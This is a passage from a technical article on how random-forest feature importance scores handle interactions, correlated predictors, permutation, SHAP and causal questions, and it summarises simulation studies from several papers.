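With two predictors, the model is Y = 4αX<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> + ε. The predictors are equivalent before the first split, so a tree can start with either one, and splitting it at 0.5 gains α²/4. Suppose the tree starts with X<sub>1</sub> and then splits both halves on X<sub>2</sub>. Where X<sub>1</sub> is small, X<sub>2</sub> has little effect and the split gains α²/16. Where X<sub>1</sub> is large, the slope of X<sub>2</sub> is three times as steep and the split gains 9α²/16. Each half holds half of the data, so the total gain from X<sub>2</sub> is 5α²/16, more than the α²/4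 from X<sub>1</sub>.

A tree that starts with X<sub>2</sub> divides the square into the same four quarters and makes the same predictions, but now X<sub>1</sub> receives the larger amount. All later splits can be the same in both trees, so the two scores of X<sub>1</sub> still differ by α²/16 at any depth. Scornet proves the result for two predictors and says that it extends directly to any number. With three predictors the gap can be larger, because the third predictor to enter a tree can receive 25α²/64, compared with 16α²/64 for the first. Moving a predictor from first to third place then adds 9α²/64 to its score.

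In additive models, by contrast, the early splits remove the most variance. Some analysts judge a predictor's importance by how close to the top of the trees it appears. When the response is a product of predictors, this measure and the impurity score would rank the predictors of a single tree in opposite orders. Scornet advises averaging over many trees when predictors are correlated, and that advice applies here too.

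### The score includes interactions but cannot separate them

Averaging makes the scores of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> equal but does not show how they affect Y. For independent predictors, a standard method separates a predictor's own effect from its interactions. The main effect of X<sub>1</sub> is the average of Y at each value of X<sub>1</sub>, over all values of X<sub>2</sub>, minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the overall mean and both main effects.

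For 4αX<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub>, the main effects are 2α(X<sub>1</sub> − 0.5) and 2α(X<sub>2</sub> − 0.5), each with variance α²/3. The interaction is 4α(X<sub>1</sub> − 0.5)(X<sub>2</sub> − 0.5), with variance α²/9. The table compares this function with three others. For all four functions, a forest that uses both orders equally often gives each predictor a normalised score of 0.50.

| Outcome, without noise | Main effect of each predictor | Interaction | Normalised scores |
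|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 50% of the variance | 0% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4αX<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> | 43% | 14% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 if A and B are both 1, otherwise 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, otherwise 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.50, 0.50 |

Each score is the predictor's main effect plus half of the interaction. The difference between main effects and interactions matters for decisions. If Y = A + B, changing A alone has the same effect on everyone. In the last row, changing A raises Y for half of the observations and lowers it for the other half.

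### A test on simulated genes

Researchers who look for genes that act together have often claimed that random forests uncover interactions. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, distinguish two meanings of this claim. A forest captures an interaction if the predictors involved rank high, and detects it if the analyst can also tell that these predictors interact.

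The researchers simulated genetic data for 1,000 people with 100 markers, which are positions in the genome where people differ. Two markers could interact, five affected disease risk only on their own and 93 had no effect. The two that could interact followed one of five patterns, from a pure product term to two separate effects without interaction. Each forest had 500 trees and drew 10 or 50 candidate markers per split. The researchers analysed 800 scenarios with 100 simulated data sets each.

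The impurity score captured the interacting markers fairly well. Seven markers had an effect, and with moderate effects, equally common variants and 50 candidates per split, both interacting markers almost always ranked in the top seven. When the other five had stronger effects, the interacting pair usually ranked below them but above the markers with no effect. The pair reached the top ranks less often with 10 candidates per split, the usual default for 100 predictors, and rarely with 2,500 markers.

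In the pattern with only a product term, however, each marker has an effect on average. In one of the published risk tables, disease risk is 35% for anyone with no copies of the variant at one or both markers, and 72% for people with two copies at both. If the variants have a frequency of 40% and the genotypes occur in their usual proportions, the average risk is 35%, 42% and 50% for people with zero, one and two copies at a given marker. A tree can find such a marker with its first split, so this test was easier than the exclusive-or pattern.

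Detection was much worse. Wright and colleagues tested three scores for pairs of markers, using only the 21 pairs that the seven markers with effects can form. One score measures how much the prediction error rises when the values of both markers are shuffled together, but this rise is also large when two markers have strong separate effects. With moderate effects, all three scores ranked the pair of interest higher when it had no interaction than when the interaction was its only effect. The best score subtracts the separate importances from the joint importance. It worked well when the interaction was strong, but failed when the other five markers had stronger effects.

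An earlier simulation study, *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* (Winham, Colby and colleagues, 2012), also found that forests get worse at detecting interactions as the number of predictors grows. The chance of detecting a marker fell faster for interacting markers than for others. With many markers, forests effectively detected only those with some effect of their own, and no longer did better than testing each marker separately with logistic regression.

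### Partial dependence and individual curves

A plot can show the direction and shape that the score omits. The oldest such plot for tree ensembles is the partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in the same 2001 paper as gradient boosting. To compute partial dependence at X<sub>1</sub> = 0.3, the analyst sets X<sub>1</sub> to 0.3 for every observation, leaves the other predictors unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this over a grid of values gives a curve. For the three predictors at the start of this section, the curves would be a rising line, a falling line and a U.

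Averaging can hide interactions completely. For exclusive-or, the partial dependence on A is 0.5 at both values, because A raises the prediction for half of the observations and lowers it for the rest. A flat curve for a predictor with a high impurity score can therefore indicate an interaction. It can also mean that the trees used the predictor to fit noise, so the analyst should check the corrected score.

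Individual curves avoid the averaging by showing how the prediction for each observation changes as X<sub>1</sub> varies. For exclusive-or, half of the curves go from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. For 4αX<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> with α = 1, the individual curves have slopes between 0 and 4, depending on X<sub>2</sub>, while the partial dependence curve has a slope of 2. Individual curves show that an effect varies, but not which predictor makes it vary unless the analyst colours them by a second predictor. They become hard to read with thousands of observations.

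Both plots can mislead when predictors are correlated. In a medical data set, for example, setting everyone's height to 190 cm gives that height to people who weigh 40 kg, and the data may contain nobody that tall and light. The model still returns a prediction from whichever leaves cover that combination, so the curve partly reflects regions where the trees had no data to learn from.

### Measuring interactions with the H-statistic

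Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a measure of interaction strength in 2008, now known as Friedman's H-statistic, which compares partial dependence functions. Let F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> be the partial dependence on each of two predictors, and F<sub>12</sub> the partial dependence on both together, all shifted to have a mean of zero. Without an interaction, F<sub>12</sub> equals F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub>. The statistic is the share of the variation in F<sub>12</sub> that the sum leaves unexplained:

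$$H^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[F_{12}(x_{i1}, x_{i2}) - F_1(x_{i1}) - F_2(x_{i2})\right]^2}{\sum_i F_{12}(x_{i1}, x_{i2})^2}$$

If a model has learned the four functions in the table exactly, H² equals the interaction share (0, 0.14, 0.33 and 1), which the normalised scores omit.

Because H² is a ratio, it can be 1 for two predictors that barely affect the prediction, as long as their small effect is entirely an interaction. It should therefore always be reported with its denominator. A forest fitted to a finite sample also contains accidental interactions, since different branches split on different predictors by chance, so H² is rarely zero even if the true effects are additive. H² is also slow to compute, because evaluating F<sub>12</sub> at each of 10,000 observations takes 100 million predictions for a single pair. Analysts therefore usually use a small sample. Unrealistic combinations of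 predictor values are a problem for H² too.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects avoid most unrealistic combinations by moving each observation only a short distance. The analyst divides the range of X<sub>j</sub> into intervals that contain equal numbers of observations. For each observation in an interval, the model predicts Y twice, with X<sub>j</sub> set to the lower end of the interval and to the upper end, and with all other predictors unchanged. The curve adds up the average differences from the lowest interval to the one that contains x:

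$$\hat{g}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \left[ f(z_k, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\setminus j}) \right]$$

Here z<sub>k−1</sub> and z<sub>k</sub> are the ends of interval k, n<sub>k</sub> is the number of observations in it, and x<sub>i,∖j</sub> are the other predictors of observation i. A person of 188 cm contributes to the curve only around 188 cm, so the calculation never combines a height of 190 cm with a weight of 40 kg unless that combination occurs in the data. Each observation needs only two predictions per predictor, while partial dependence needs one per grid value.

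Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, turn these curves into importance scores. The variance of a predictor's curve measures its main effect. To measure the total effect, which includes interactions, they join individual differences from neighbouring intervals into many separate curves, rather than averaging the differences within each interval, and take the variance over all the curves together.

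Zhu and Apley give the example f = X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + 2(X<sub>1</sub> − 0.5)(X<sub>2</sub> − 0.5), with independent uniform predictors. Moving X<sub>1</sub> across an interval of width w changes the prediction by 2wX<sub>2</sub>, which ranges from 0 to 2w and averages w, so the ordinary curve is a straight line with variance 0.083. The separate curves have slopes from 0 to 2, and their variance, with unlimited data, is 0.111. The difference, 0.028, is the variance of the interaction. An impurity score that averages over both orders would be 0.097, and the main effect and the interaction could not be separated from that number alone. Zhu and Apley also prove that the total effect is always larger than the main effect unless the model is additive in that predictor, when the two are equal.

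The result depends on how the differences are joined. One version joins the smallest differences in every interval into one curve, the next smallest into another, and so on. If the model's predictions are noisy, this version sorts the noise into consistently low and consistently high curves, which look like an interaction. Zhu and Apley observed that this exaggerated interactions in some random forests and boosted trees. Their other version joins differences from observations with similar values of the other predictors, so the noise partly cancels.

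Unlike impurity scores, these measures do not add up to the variance of the predictions, and Zhu and Apley reject the requirement that they should. In the previous section's model with three equal coefficients, a forest gave each of the two highly correlated predictors twice the score of the independent one. If a fitted model had exactly that formula, these measures would give all three predictors the same value, 0.083, whatever the correlation. But they describe the fitted model, so they would still give X<sub>1</sub> a higher value than X<sub>2</sub> if a forest had mostly used X<sub>1</sub> in place of X<sub>2</sub>.

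In one simulation, Zhu and Apley fitted neural networks to 100 data sets of 200 observations each, with two almost identical predictors and no interaction. The square roots of the main effects should have been about 0.29 and 0.30. The estimates averaged 0.288 and 0.307, but in the worst data set they were 0.20 and 0.38. The scores depend on how the model happened to divide the effect between the two predictors, and with so few observations that division varied between data sets.

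### Splitting a whole ensemble into curves and surfaces

The table's separation into main effects and interactions works for any number of independent predictors. It splits a model into a constant, one curve for each predictor, one surface for each pair, and further terms for larger groups. This is the Hoeffding decomposition, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Later work extended it to correlated predictors by requiring each component to average to zero when some, but not all, of its predictors are held fixed. This condition makes the decomposition unique, and an interaction appears only if simpler terms cannot represent it.

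With correlated predictors, the rule has a surprising consequence. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, consider the function X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub>, where both predictors are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, X<sub>2</sub> has no main effect. Otherwise its main effect is

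$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(X_2^2 - 1)$$

which is a U-shaped curve for positive ρ, and X<sub>1</sub> gains a matching term. As the correlation grows, the product X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> becomes more like the square of a single predictor, so the curves can represent more of it. The variance of the remaining interaction is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²), which falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.45 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.9. A small interaction in the decomposition can therefore mean only that the data do not allow anyone to distinguish it from a curved main effect.

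Estimating the decomposition from data was long impractical for correlated predictors. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) presents an algorithm that relies on a tree's predictions being constant within each leaf. For each tree, the algorithm extends all the cut points on each predictor into a grid, and each component takes one value per grid cell. Least squares then chooses these values so that the components add up to the tree's predictions and meet the zero-average condition as closely as possible. The algorithm sums the results over all the trees and, by default, includes no interactions beyond pairs of predictors.

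Bénard tested a method for estimating interactions from tree ensembles on 5,000 simulated observations. Each pair of the six predictors had a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome was sin(2πX<sub>1</sub>) + X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> + X<sub>3</sub>X<sub>4</sub> plus noise. The mean squared error of the estimated interaction between X<sub>3</sub> and X<sub>4</sub> was 0.04 for a boosted model, small compared with the interaction's true variance of 0.45, and 0.29 for a random forest. Bénard compared the estimates with the components of the true function, so these errors also include whatever the models failed to learn.

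On nine public data sets, the curves and pairwise surfaces together missed only 0.1% to 3% of the variance of the output. For house prices in California, the curve for longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, and the interaction between longitude and latitude makes up 4% of the variance of the predictions. In hourly data from a bike-rental system, rentals peak at commuting times on weekdays and in the middle of the day at weekends, which shows up as an interaction between the hour and the day of the week. Rentals also drop in very hot or very cold weather. Impurity scores would give hour, weekday and temperature one number each, without showing these patterns.

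The computation required grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so the algorithm suits boosted models better than forests, whose trees Bénard prunes first. It also needs access to the trees, which some commercial software does not provide. The decomposition reproduces any overfitting in the model and cannot show an interaction that the trees did not capture. Bénard's largest data set has 81 predictors, which means 81 curves and up to 3,240 pairs, so the analyst still needs a score to decide which to look at first.

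## Do permutation scores and Shapley values give a better ranking?

The impurity score gives credit to noise, divides credit arbitrarily among similar predictors and doesn't show interactions, so many analysts use permutation or SHAP scores instead. These avoid some of the faults, but neither ranks predictors better for every purpose. When several predictors carry the same information, permutation and SHAP scores can give completely different rankings because they remove a predictor in different ways.

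### Four ways to remove a predictor

A **permutation score** is the increase in a model's error on observations outside its training data after one predictor's values are shuffled among those observations. Shuffling keeps the predictor's distribution but breaks its connection to Y and to the other predictors. The score takes little computation because the model isn't refitted.

**Conditional permutation** preserves more of the relationships between predictors. It replaces each value with one drawn from observations that have similar values of the other predictors, so a person who is 190 cm tall receives the weight of another tall person. The rise in error then reflects only the information that weight adds to height. However, the analyst must estimate how each predictor is distributed given all the others, which is difficult.

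A **drop-and-refit score**, also called LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), is the rise in error when the analyst refits the model without a predictor. It requires one new model for each predictor.

A **SHAP score** starts from individual predictions. For an observation x and a set S of predictors, let f<sub>S</sub>(x) be the average prediction when only the predictors in S are fixed at their values in x. The Shapley value of predictor X<sub>j</sub> is

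$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[f_{S\cup\{j\}}(x) - f_S(x)\right]$$

where p is the number of predictors and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out X<sub>j</sub>. The weights average the change in prediction over all orders in which one could fix the predictors. The SHAP score is the mean absolute value of φ<sub>j</sub> over the observations.

The TreeSHAP algorithm makes this feasible for tree ensembles. To find f<sub>S</sub>(x), it sends x down each tree. At a split on a predictor in S, it follows the branch that x belongs to. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training data.

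In the earlier example Y = 3A + B, the prediction for an observation with A = 1 and B = 1 is 4. The average prediction is 2 with neither predictor fixed, 3.5 with only A fixed and 2.5 with only B fixed. A's Shapley value is the average of 3.5 − 2 and 4 − 2.5, which is 1.5, and B's is 0.5.

Because A and B are independent, all the scores rank A first. The permutation and conditional permutation scores are both 4.5 for A and 0.5 for B. These are twice the drop-and-refit scores of 2.25 and 0.25, because shuffling a predictor gives the model wrong values, which increase the error more than refitting without that predictor does. Only the SHAP scores, 1.5 and 0.5, have the same 3 to 1 ratio as the coefficients, since they average absolute changes instead of squared ones.

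### Two identical predictors

Now let Y be a fair coin toss coded 0 and 1, and let X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> always equal Y. A forest in which half the trees split on X<sub>1</sub> and half on X<sub>2</sub> makes no errors, and neither does a forest that uses only X<sub>1</sub>. The table gives the scores for both forests, with squared error as the loss.

| Score | Balanced forest: X<sub>1</sub> | Balanced forest: X<sub>2</sub> | Forest using only X<sub>1</sub>: X<sub>1</sub> | Forest using only X<sub>1</sub>: X<sub>2</sub> |
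|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Permutation | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop-and-refit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP (TreeSHAP) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Permutation and SHAP scores describe a particular forest, so they depend on which of the two predictors that forest happens to use. Conditional permutation and drop-and-refit scores are zero for both predictors in both forests, because either predictor can replace the other. An analyst who deleted every predictor with a score of zero would delete both and lose all the information about Y.

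The permutation scores also depend on the software. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) distinguishes three versions. Scikit-learn measures the error of the whole forest on new data, which gives 0.125 here. The R package ranger measures each tree's error on its out-of-bag observations and averages the results, which gives 0.25. An option in the package randomForestSRC shuffles the predictor separately for each tree and then measures the error of the averaged predictions, which gives 0.0625.

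The same kind of disagreement occurs with real data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues fit a forest to 731 days of bike rentals in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024). The forest explained 90% of the variance in the test data, but the permutation and drop-and-refit scores ranked temperature, season, humidity and the time since the start of the data in different orders.

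### What would a score of zero mean?

The null importance framework of Raskutti and colleagues groups scores by what a predictor must lack to score zero. The table applies the framework's five notions of irrelevance to X<sub>2</sub> in the coin example.

| Notion | A predictor is irrelevant if | X<sub>2</sub> in the coin example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the model's prediction | depends on the forest |
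| Marginal | it carries no information about Y on its own | relevant |
| Conditional | it adds no information once all other predictors are known | irrelevant |
| Risk-based | the best model of a given type predicts equally well without it | irrelevant |
| Causal | an intervention on it would not change Y | unknown from these data |

Conditional relevance and risk-based relevance coincide only under extra conditions. Suppose X<sub>1</sub> is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both X<sub>2</sub> and Y equal X<sub>1</sub>². Then X<sub>2</sub> is conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information to X<sub>1</sub>. But a linear regression predicts Y perfectly with X<sub>2</sub> and fails without it, so X<sub>2</sub> is relevant in the risk-based sense for linear models. The loss function also matters, because removing a predictor that affects only the spread of Y, not its mean, leaves the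 smallest achievable squared error unchanged.

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of relevance a method is meant to measure from the kind that a score of zero rules out. With unlimited data, a drop-and-refit score is zero exactly when the predictor is irrelevant in the risk-based sense. This isn't guaranteed for Shapley values of predictive accuracy. If X<sub>1</sub> influences X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> influences X<sub>3</sub>, and only X<sub>3</sub> influences Y directly, then X<sub>1</sub> is useless for predicting Y once X<sub>3</sub> is available, but it still receives credit from the sets of predictors that lack X<sub>3</sub>.

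They list the impurity score's target as "unclear". Their counterexample is a pair of identical predictors, which can both score above zero, like the two thermometers in the second section. This assessment applies to ordinary greedy trees. In totally randomised trees with unlimited data, a score of zero does have an exact meaning, as that section explained.

Their simulations use ten kinds of data with 18 predictors each, 12 of them pure noise. Raskutti and colleagues gave most methods the true prediction function, so that differences between scores would not come from a badly fitted model. The impurity score needs a tree, so they fitted one for it. For regression with 500 observations, the results included the following:

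- With pairs of nearly identical predictors that both enter the true function, permutation and impurity scores gave both members high importance. Drop-and-refit scores were so small that the relevant predictors were lost among the noise predictors.
- With chains like the one above, the Shapley method gave more credit to the intermediate links than any other method did.
- When Y depended only on interactions, drop-and-refit scores missed the signal, because the refitted models failed to learn it.

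The impurity score otherwise behaved much like the drop-and-refit score. Raskutti and colleagues do not rank the methods, because a method that fails under one definition of irrelevance may succeed under another.

They also applied 12 methods to 300 molecular measurements from 461 breast tumours. The methods differed mainly in how widely they spread importance across the predictors, which accounted for 80% of the variation between their results. Redundancy among the predictors is a likely reason. The median predictor's strongest correlation with any other was 0.72, and a method that credits only unique information gave every predictor a score of zero.

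### Shuffling creates impossible observations

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that permutation scores, like partial dependence plots, depend on predictions in regions without training data. In their example, a model that includes sex and pregnancy status has to make predictions for pregnant men after shuffling.

One simulation used ten predictors with known coefficients and 2,000 observations. Five of the predictors had a coefficient of 1. When all ten were independent, permutation scores from random forests ranked them correctly. When two of those five were correlated at 0.9, the forests' scores ranked that pair above the other three, and often above a predictor with a coefficient of 1.2. Scores from neural networks had the same error. Scores from linear regression did not, because a correctly specified linear model still predicts well outside the data.

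A second simulation shows why the forest errs. Y depends only on X<sub>1</sub>, but X<sub>2</sub> is strongly correlated with X<sub>1</sub>, so nearly all observations lie near the diagonal of the square. A leaf that covers an empty corner bases its prediction on the observations at whichever end of the diagonal it also covers. Some trees form these leaves by splitting on X<sub>1</sub> and others by splitting on X<sub>2</sub>, so the forest's prediction in the corners varies with X<sub>2</sub>. Shuffling moves many observations into these corners.

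Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or refitting. For linear regression, they show what each approach measures:

| Score | Expected value for a predictor with coefficient β |
|---|---|
| Permutation | 2β² × variance of X<sub>j</sub> |
| Conditional permutation | 2β² × variance of X<sub>j</sub> given the other predictors |
| Drop-and-refit | β² × variance of X<sub>j</sub> given the other predictors |

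If two normally distributed predictors have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance of each remains once the other is known. The last two scores then give a predictor with a coefficient of 1 the same importance as an independent one with a coefficient of 0.44. If the aim is to rank coefficients, these scores therefore understate correlated predictors instead of overstating them. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this and suggest removing pairs of predictors together.

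*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) defends free shuffling because evaluating a model on unusual inputs shows more of its mechanism, which is useful for checking whether the model is safe. The paper also treats permutation and conditional permutation as the two ends of a scale. The analyst can choose any set of predictors, shuffle X<sub>j</sub> in a way that preserves its relationship with them, and measure importance relative to that set.

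A common version of conditional permutation predicts X<sub>j</sub> from the other predictors and shuffles only the prediction errors. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can still create points outside the range of the data, and extends the objection to SHAP. The paper's remedy is to convert each predictor's ranks to a normal scale, shuffle the prediction errors on that scale, and convert the results back, so that no value leaves the observed range. If the converted predictors jointly follow a normal distribution, the new points have exactly the same distribution as the original data.

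### Testing whether shuffling went too far

Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose the TRIP test, which checks whether a permutation score is trustworthy before the analyst runs a slower method. The analyst adds a column of random numbers to the data and grows the forest. The analyst then shuffles a predictor and measures how far each observation lies from the training observations that share its leaves. If these distances are larger than those after shuffling the random column, the model had to predict far from its training data.

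In simulations with 500 observations and eight predictors, two of them correlated at 0.75, nearly all p-values for the correlated pair were about 0.0001, while the median for each independent predictor was well above 0.5. The test also flagged two predictors whose paired values lay on a circle, which made them uncorrelated but strongly dependent. At a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, and the scores were only slightly inflated.

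TRIP detects extrapolation but doesn't show what the right score would be. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the correct one, although it measures something different from the permutation score. In one of their simulations, with two blocks of three correlated predictors, the permutation score ranked the two independent predictors last and the conditional score ranked them first. If Y was the sum of all eight predictors, as in their first simulation, the coefficients were equal and neither ranking reflects them.

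The test also fails when there are many predictors, because distances in high dimensions become nearly equal. Foote and Krizanc saw this with 50 to 150 observations and at most 250 predictors, far fewer predictors than in genetic data. They suggest first combining the predictors into a few components, but the scores then describe the components rather than the original predictors.

### What the permutation score of a forest converges to

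Extrapolation would matter less if the forest predicted well everywhere, but Bénard and colleagues show that a problem would remain. They prove that, as the data grow, the versions in scikit-learn and ranger converge to a sum of three terms:

- the explained variance that is lost when the predictor is removed from the model, called the total Sobol index when divided by the variance of Y;
- the same quantity computed as if the predictor were independent of the others;
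- a term that is zero for independent predictors and grows with dependence.

If a predictor has coefficient 1, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with another predictor, the terms are 0.19, 1 and 0.81. They add up to 2, the value in Hooker and Mentch's formula, but the model would lose only 0.19 of predictive power without this predictor.

Whether the limit is the wrong measure depends on what the ranking is for. Bénard and colleagues distinguish finding a small set of predictors that predicts well from ranking every influential predictor for experts to study. If the effects are additive, the limit is proportional to the variance of each predictor's own effect, which suits the second purpose. If there are both interactions and correlation among the predictors, the limit can mislead for either purpose.

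In one example, Y equals 1.5X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> when X<sub>3</sub> is positive and X<sub>4</sub>X<sub>5</sub> when it is negative, plus noise. Removing X<sub>3</sub> would lower the share of the variance of Y that the predictors can explain by 47 percentage points. Removing X<sub>1</sub> would lower it by only 7, because X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> have a correlation of 0.9. The randomForestSRC version of permutation importance, as a share of the variance of Y, converges to 0.47 for X<sub>3</sub> and 1.0 for X<sub>1</sub>, so it ranks X<sub>1</sub> above X<sub>3</sub>.

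Their alternative, the Sobol-MDA, estimates how much accuracy a forest loses without a predictor X<sub>j</sub>, and it does so without growing a new forest. Each observation goes down both branches at every split on X<sub>j</sub>, so it reaches several leaves. Its prediction is the average outcome of the training observations that reach the same set of leaves. The score is the resulting rise in out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of Y. In the example, it was 0.45 for X<sub>3</sub> and 0.05 for X<sub>1</sub>.

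Bénard and colleagues then simulated 200 predictors in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within groups and one relevant predictor in each group. The table shows how often each score ranked the five relevant predictors above all the others.

| Score | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sobol-MDA | 90% |
| Permutation, randomForestSRC version | 33% |
| Permutation, ranger version | 0% |
| A drop-and-refit method | 0% |

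It is surprising that the drop-and-refit method fails, because it estimates the right quantity. But it splits the 1,000 observations several times, which makes its estimates too noisy. A method can therefore target the correct population value and still rank predictors poorly in a sample.

The Sobol-MDA also depends on the trees. Its theory excludes predictors that are exact copies of each other. In the balanced forest of the coin example, it would be 0.25 for each predictor instead of zero. Trees that split on X<sub>1</sub> never split on X<sub>2</sub>, so without X<sub>1</sub> they can predict only the average.

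### SHAP scores and fitted noise

SHAP scores measure how far a predictor moves the model's predictions, without using the outcomes, so they include movements that the model learned from noise. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) reports that the SHAP score of the passenger ID in the Titanic forest was well above zero, as its impurity score had been. The permutation score on out-of-bag observations was not inflated in this way.

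Computing SHAP values only for out-of-bag observations did not solve the problem, because the score averages their absolute values, which cannot cancel. If a tree raises the prediction for some ID numbers and lowers it for others, both changes add to the ID's importance. Loecher instead multiplied each SHAP value by the observed outcome before averaging, as the MDI-oob correction does with its prediction changes, and the ID's score fell almost to zero.

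Loecher also simulated 1,000 observations of 50 predictors, five of them relevant, and grew 100 deep trees. The ordinary impurity score had an AUC of 0.10 for separating relevant from irrelevant predictors, compared with 0.66 for SHAP and 0.65 for the permutation score. The best corrected impurity score did better than all three, with an AUC of 0.92.

Correlation between predictors also causes errors in TreeSHAP, because the weights it uses when it follows both branches are right only if the predictors are independent. When Bénard and colleagues computed their own score with TreeSHAP's rule for ignoring a predictor, the score of X<sub>1</sub> in the interaction example rose from 0.05 to 0.22, while the true value is 0.07.

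### The impurity score can itself be a Shapley value

Supporters of SHAP often point to its foundation in game theory. The Shapley value is the only way to divide a total that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors receive equal shares, a contributor that adds nothing in any combination receives zero, and a contributor that adds at least as much in every combination never receives less.

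Sutera and colleagues proved that impurity scores satisfy all four under the assumptions of Louppe and colleagues' theorem on totally randomised trees. In their proof, the value of a set of predictors is the information it carries about Y. In the coin example, X<sub>1</sub> adds one bit if it comes first and nothing if it comes after X<sub>2</sub>, so each predictor's Shapley value is half a bit.

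If the trees choose the best of several candidates, two of the conditions fail. Two predictors that contribute equally may receive different scores, and a predictor that adds more than another in every combination may receive a lower score.

The Shapley formula therefore does not by itself guarantee a better ranking, because its conditions determine how to divide a total but not which total to divide. In Sutera and colleagues' result, the total is information about Y, whereas in SHAP it is the difference between a fitted model's prediction and its average prediction. SHAP therefore gives nothing to a predictor that the forest has masked, and it divides any noise the forest has fitted among the predictors.

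### Choosing a score

Ewald and colleagues cite a survey in which practitioners chose between interpretation methods mostly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or agreement with their own intuition. Their guide instead starts from the question the user wants to answer. For example, a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers would need one score to find out which ones are associated with a disease, and a different score to find out whether one of them is still worth measuring when the others are available.

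Permutation scores can fail even on the first question, which they seem suited to answer. Suppose X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are identical and unrelated to Y, and a model predicts X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub>. The prediction is always zero, so the two predictors do not increase the error. If all variables have variance 1, shuffling X<sub>1</sub> raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so an irrelevant predictor scores 2. For the second question, a drop-and-refit score is the most direct choice if the sample is large enough to measure small differences in error.

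Comparing permutation scores with scores from refitted models can also show that predictors overlap. In hourly bike rental data, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high by permutation but low when they shuffled it and refitted the model. This is probably because other weather and calendar variables can replace it. A gap like this is a reason to score the overlapping predictors as a group.

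| Score | Question answered | Data used | Redundant predictors | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity | How much did splits on this predictor reduce impurity? | training data | share the credit, or one takes it all | credits noise, especially for predictors with many cut points |
| Permutation | How much does this model's error rise if the values are scrambled? | out-of-bag or new data | credit follows the model's use of them, often inflated | predictions for impossible observations |
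| Conditional permutation | How much does this model's error rise without the predictor's unique information? | out-of-bag or new data, and a model of each predictor given the others | all score near zero | the distribution given the others is hard to estimate |
| Drop-and-refit | How much worse is a new model without the predictor? | training and new data, one refit per predictor | all score near zero | small differences drown in noise |
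| Sobol-MDA | How much explained variance would be lost without the predictor? | training and out-of-bag data | all score low if the trees also split on the substitutes | exact copies; available only for random forests |
| SHAP | How far does the predictor move this model's predictions? | predictions, often for the training data | credit follows the model's use of them | ignores outcomes, so it credits fitted noise |

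## Does a high score mean that the predictor causes the outcome?

Every score so far describes how a predictor helps a model predict Y, whereas a causal claim is about what would happen to Y if someone changed the predictor. A barometer reading predicts storms, but changing the reading doesn't cause one. Hain and Jurowetzki (2020) point out in *Introduction to Rare-Event Predictive Modeling for Inferential Statisticians* that predictive models exploit correlation and make no assumption about which variable affects which. By contrast, economists who want to estimate one causal effect will give up much of a model's explanatory power to keep that estimate unbiased. A forest can therefore predict very well even if its top predictors have no effect on Y, and a strong cause can rank at the bottom.

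### Confounders, mediators, colliders and consequences

Researchers draw causal structures as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A predictor's score depends heavily on where it and the other predictors are in this graph.

A confounder affects both a predictor and the outcome. Hot weather raises ice cream sales, and it raises drownings because more people swim. A forest trained to predict drownings without temperature data gives ice cream sales a high score, although ice cream does not cause drownings. Confounding can also hide a real cause. Fire engines reduce the damage from a fire, but larger fires get more engines and do more damage. If the data omit the size of the fire and the two effects cancel out, the number of engines scores close to zero.

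*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes predictive models that gave substantial importance to a variable called personnel, which has no causal link to the target. The two correlated because of confounding with size. The models performed well on test data but poorly on what-if questions.

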